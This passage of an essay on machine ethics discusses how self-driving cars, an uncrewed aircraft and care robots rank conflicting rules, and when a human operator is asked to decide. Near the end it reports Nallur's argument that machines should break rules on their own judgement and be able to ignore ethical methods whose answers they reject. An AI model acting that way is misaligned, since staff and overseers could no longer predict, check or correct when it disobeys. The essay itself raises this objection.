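| Squeeze past within the lane | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cross the lane boundary | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cross it on a longer path | Yes | No | Yes |

Getting past has the highest priority, and taking a short path has the lowest. The other two rules are in between and are not ranked against each other. Stopping is therefore the worst option, and the shorter way across the boundary is better than the longer one. The rulebook does not determine whether squeezing past is better than crossing, because each breaks a rule that the other obeys, so the manufacturer can choose between them.

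Censi and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage, since a specification need not settle details that nobody cares about. But if the obstacle is a stopped cyclist, the cyclist may care a great deal about how much room the car leaves, so somebody has to decide which pairs of rules are safe to leave unranked.

As expected, the car's path depended on how the researchers ranked the two rules in their planning software. When lane keeping ranked above clearance, the car stayed in its lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked higher, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave more room.

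Some changes to a rulebook provably never reverse a preference it already contains. Engineers can rank an unranked pair of rules, merge rules of equal rank into one score, or add a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore publish a basic rulebook and let manufacturers fill in the details without reversing its preferences. Local laws are harder to add, because a duty such as making way for ambulances should not rank below passengers' comfort. Adding a rule higher up can reverse earlier preferences, so engineers would have to recheck the car's behaviour.

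### Choosing which vehicle to hit

Another of their experiments shows how much a ranking can matter. The researchers gave the planning software false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision.

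When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. The researchers then made it a higher priority to avoid collisions that would be the car's fault than collisions that another driver would cause. With this change, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

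This ranking makes the car collide at a higher speed to avoid being at fault. One argument for this is that swerving endangers people who have done nothing wrong. But the ranking also protects the manufacturer from liability, and a passenger might prefer the slower collision.

Censi and colleagues say engineers should not choose such priorities. They want national or global regulations to set the important ones, especially those about safety and liability, after an informed public debate. The US Department of Transportation took a similar view in its 2016 guidance. According to Streetsblog USA's *Will U.S. DOT's Self-Driving Car Rules Make Streets Safer* (2016), companies should transparently develop their methods for resolving conflicts, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users.

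The article also points out that lower speeds reduce the need for such choices. In the experiment, a car travelling at 7 metres per second instead of 9.5 could have stopped in 7 metres and would not have had to choose which vehicle to hit.

Debating every priority in public would be a large task. NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules in a limited area, and Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They would sort these into about a dozen priority groups, which the public could discuss more easily than 200 rules. Manas and colleagues describe a later version of the method in which every rule belongs to a group and all the groups are ranked, so any two rules have a relative priority.

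### Breaking the rules as little as possible

Minimum-violation planning applies a ranking of the rules when a vehicle cannot satisfy them all. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) compare paths on the highest-ranked rule first. A lower rule matters only if the paths tie on every rule above it.

Ranking rules in strict order can make tiny differences decisive. If one path violates the top rule by 3.005 and another by 3.006, the robot chooses the first, even if it does far worse on every other rule. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into bands and treat those in the same band as equal. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h might count the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would fall in a worse band.

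In the example of a broken-down vehicle, avoiding collisions ranks first, then making progress, then staying in the lane. The table gives the violation band for each rule.

| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Leaving the lane | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, and get slightly further | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
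| Stay in the lane behind the vehicle | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined score is 32 times the collision band, plus 4 times the progress band, plus the lane band. These multipliers preserve the ranking because the lower rules always add up to less than one band of a higher rule. The lane band is at most 3, which is less than 4, and progress and lane together contribute at most 27, which is less than 32. The software can then search for a low combined score, which is much faster than optimising the rules one after another.

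The bands also affect the decision. The third path in the table makes slightly more progress than the first two, so the car would choose it if there were no bands. The bands make all three paths tie on progress, and the car returns to its lane. Whoever sets the width of the bands therefore makes part of the ethical judgement.

For their main tests, the researchers ranked 12 rules. Avoiding collisions was second, after the vehicle's own physical limits, and making way for ambulances was third. Staying in the lane was sixth and keeping to the schedule was last. A car with this ranking would apparently wait behind the broken-down van, since waiting would only put it behind schedule. The paper's small example leads to the opposite decision.

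The tests used 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The new method planned a path in 0.38 seconds on average, while optimising the rules one after another took 4.9 seconds and found no usable path in 51.3% of scenarios. When both methods succeeded, their paths were almost equally good. In one scenario, the simulated car moved aside for an ambulance, returned to its lane and braked hard when an impatient driver cut in.

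These results show that software can apply a long ranking quickly, but not that people would agree with the ranking. The researchers have not yet tested the method on real roads. Their simulations assumed that other road users keep moving at a constant velocity, an assumption that is least reliable in emergencies, when a car is most likely to need the method.

### An aircraft that may break the rules of the air

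Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster used a ranking of ethical principles for an uncrewed aircraft in their 2016 study, which included the choice of emergency landing places. Dennis and Fisher explain that the aircraft also reasoned about the rules of the air. The ranking, called an ethical policy, allowed two principles to tie but did not allow them to be left unranked, as a rulebook does.

The uncrewed aircraft may break a rule of the air only if every lawful plan is worse. For example, two aircraft that meet head-on must both turn right. If the other aircraft turns left by mistake, turning right would take the uncrewed aircraft into its path. Turning left would break the rule but avoid a collision, which the policy would treat as more serious than breaking the rule. The uncrewed aircraft could not turn left merely to save fuel if turning right would harm nobody.

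The researchers used model checking to prove that the software chooses the most ethical plan available, according to its policy and beliefs. As with the smart home's fire check, the proof does not cover mistaken beliefs. It also does not cover lawful plans that the aircraft's planning software never proposed.

### A robot that leaves its task to help

In 2015, Dennis and colleagues studied a robot that diverts people from a hole and uses a similar order of priorities. It chooses only from the actions least dangerous to the people nearby, even if that means leaving its route to a target and bumping into someone.

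In the version built for model checking, the robot compares the remaining actions by how much danger they pose to it, then chooses the one that brings it closest to its target. Human safety therefore ranks first, the robot's own safety second and the task last.

Dennis and colleagues say that such a robot may break rules only for "justifiably ethical reasons". They turned this into a property that a model checker can test: the robot may choose an action that it predicts will let a person fall into the hole only if it predicts the same result for every other action. Like the aircraft proof, this check is limited because it depends on what the robot predicts.

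The ranking works well here because a collision between a small robot and a person is clearly better than a fall. In a care home, a collision with a frail person could cause the fall the robot is trying to prevent. The robot would need to estimate both risks, because a fixed ranking of "fall" above "collision" would be too crude.

### Are the right rules enough?

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that nobody can write rules of conduct for every possible circumstance. A driver may have a rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both lights appear at once. Turing wrote that stopping might seem safest but could cause further difficulty later.

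Rankings partly answer this objection. If "stop at red" outranks "go at green", the driver stops, even though nobody foresaw the fault. A robot can also use a rulebook to compare any set of outcomes, even if all of them are bad. But a ranking covers only what someone wrote down. If a car has no rule about animals, it will drive noisily past a field of nervous horses whenever that is the quickest route. The British regulations cover unforeseen cases with an exception for "circumstances outside the control of the driver", which a person can interpret sensibly but an engineer cannot easily turn into a formula.

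Another objection is that the law permits some wrong acts and forbids some right ones. For example, a household robot may lawfully film an unsuspecting visitor, but a British driver who edges past a red light to let an ambulance through commits an offence, even if the road is clear and the patient could die because of the delay.

A stricter house rule can deal with the filming, but the ambulance case is harder. An engineer could rank making way for ambulances above stopping at red lights, but the manufacturer would then be deciding which laws its cars obey. Ideally, legislators would add an exception, as they did for solid lines. Until they do, the manufacturer has to choose between a car that sometimes blocks an ambulance and one that deliberately breaks the law.

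*A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics* sets out the separate views of Nallur, Dennis and colleagues. Nallur argues that machines should be able to break rules to help others, as people sometimes do. Psychologists call this pro-social rule breaking. A machine would use several methods of ethical reasoning and could ignore any that gave an unacceptable answer. Nallur admits that a machine able to ignore one method could ignore them all.

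That is a serious drawback for a care home. The aircraft and the rescue robot also break rules, but according to an order that engineers wrote down beforehand and can check. Staff could find out in advance when such a robot would disobey an instruction, which would be much harder to predict with Nallur's approach.

Codes also reflect the people their writers consulted. The experts who reviewed the rules for the exercise robot were all academics, and no patient took part in the negotiation over outdoor tracking. The collision experiment raises the same concern, because a company that may have to pay for accidents has an interest in ranking fault above harm. Wider consultation would help, but pedestrians and passengers may still want different priorities after hearing each other's arguments.

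The main argument for relying on public rules is that people can contest, audit and amend them. Anyone can read the exceptions for solid lines and argue that the limit for overtaking bicycles should be 15 mph instead of 10. Outsiders cannot do this with a developer's private judgement, which they may not even know about. When Tesla let its cars roll through stop signs, the regulator could point to a public rule the cars were breaking. Without that rule, it would have had to show that the manoeuvre was dangerous at the low speeds and quiet junctions where Tesla allowed it.

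This argument is weaker when rules conflict, because traffic codes seldom specify which of two rules matters more. A manufacturer can encode every public rule faithfully and still make the most important decisions privately by choosing how to rank them. In the collision experiment, both versions of the car had a rule against collisions, but they hit different vehicles.

Following the rules therefore seems enough in most ordinary situations, provided engineers include the exceptions. The ranking used to resolve conflicts between rules should also be public, at least for rules that affect people's safety or rights. Manufacturers could keep their priorities about comfort private. A published ranking may still be wrong, but the people who bear the consequences can object to it before an accident.

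### Asking a person

A robot could also ask someone what to do when its rules conflict. Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automated checker approve any deliberate violation. If neither approves, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. This would work well in the van example, because the car can wait safely while an operator looks at its camera images and decides whether the van has broken down.

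In the collision experiment, the car would reach the vehicle in its own lane in about 1.5 seconds, even with full braking. An operator could barely understand the question in that time. For such emergencies, people have to decide in advance by choosing the ranking.

Many conflicts in care homes fall between these extremes. A robot can ask a person what to do only if it can get an answer and act on it before the deadline. Suppose the robot must call for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm, and placing the call takes 30 seconds. It can then spend up to 90 seconds asking. It also needs a default in case nobody answers, which here should be to call.

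The right default when a resident doesn't respond depends on the situation. A robot should get help if the resident has fallen, because they may be unconscious, but it should treat silence as a refusal if it has asked for permission to film.

It is also not always clear whom to ask. Nallur and colleagues describe a telepresence robot, which lets relatives or carers see and talk to an older person by video. A carer may want to check on someone who is in the bedroom and expects privacy. If the robot asks the carer, the carer will probably tell it to turn on the camera, but the older person may tell it not to.

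Nallur proposes recording the preferences of everyone affected beforehand, so that the robot can consult them when its principles conflict. The robot can then act without delay, and residents can consider the question calmly in advance. Carers and medical experts told the researchers that specific, measurable facts about a case determine whether privacy or well-being should come first. A resident might, for example, agree to let the camera turn on after a suspected fall but not because a relative is curious. But recorded preferences can become outdated, and the two people may have recorded opposite ones. The care home then needs a rule about whose preference prevails. For a camera in someone's bedroom, it should normally be that person's.

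Even when there is time to ask, a robot that asks too often may get careless answers. An operator who approves a hundred harmless line crossings a day may approve the next one without checking for oncoming traffic. If operators keep giving the same answer in the same circumstances, engineers could propose a new exception for those circumstances and have the people responsible for the rules review it. The robot would then need to ask only about cases that are still in doubt.
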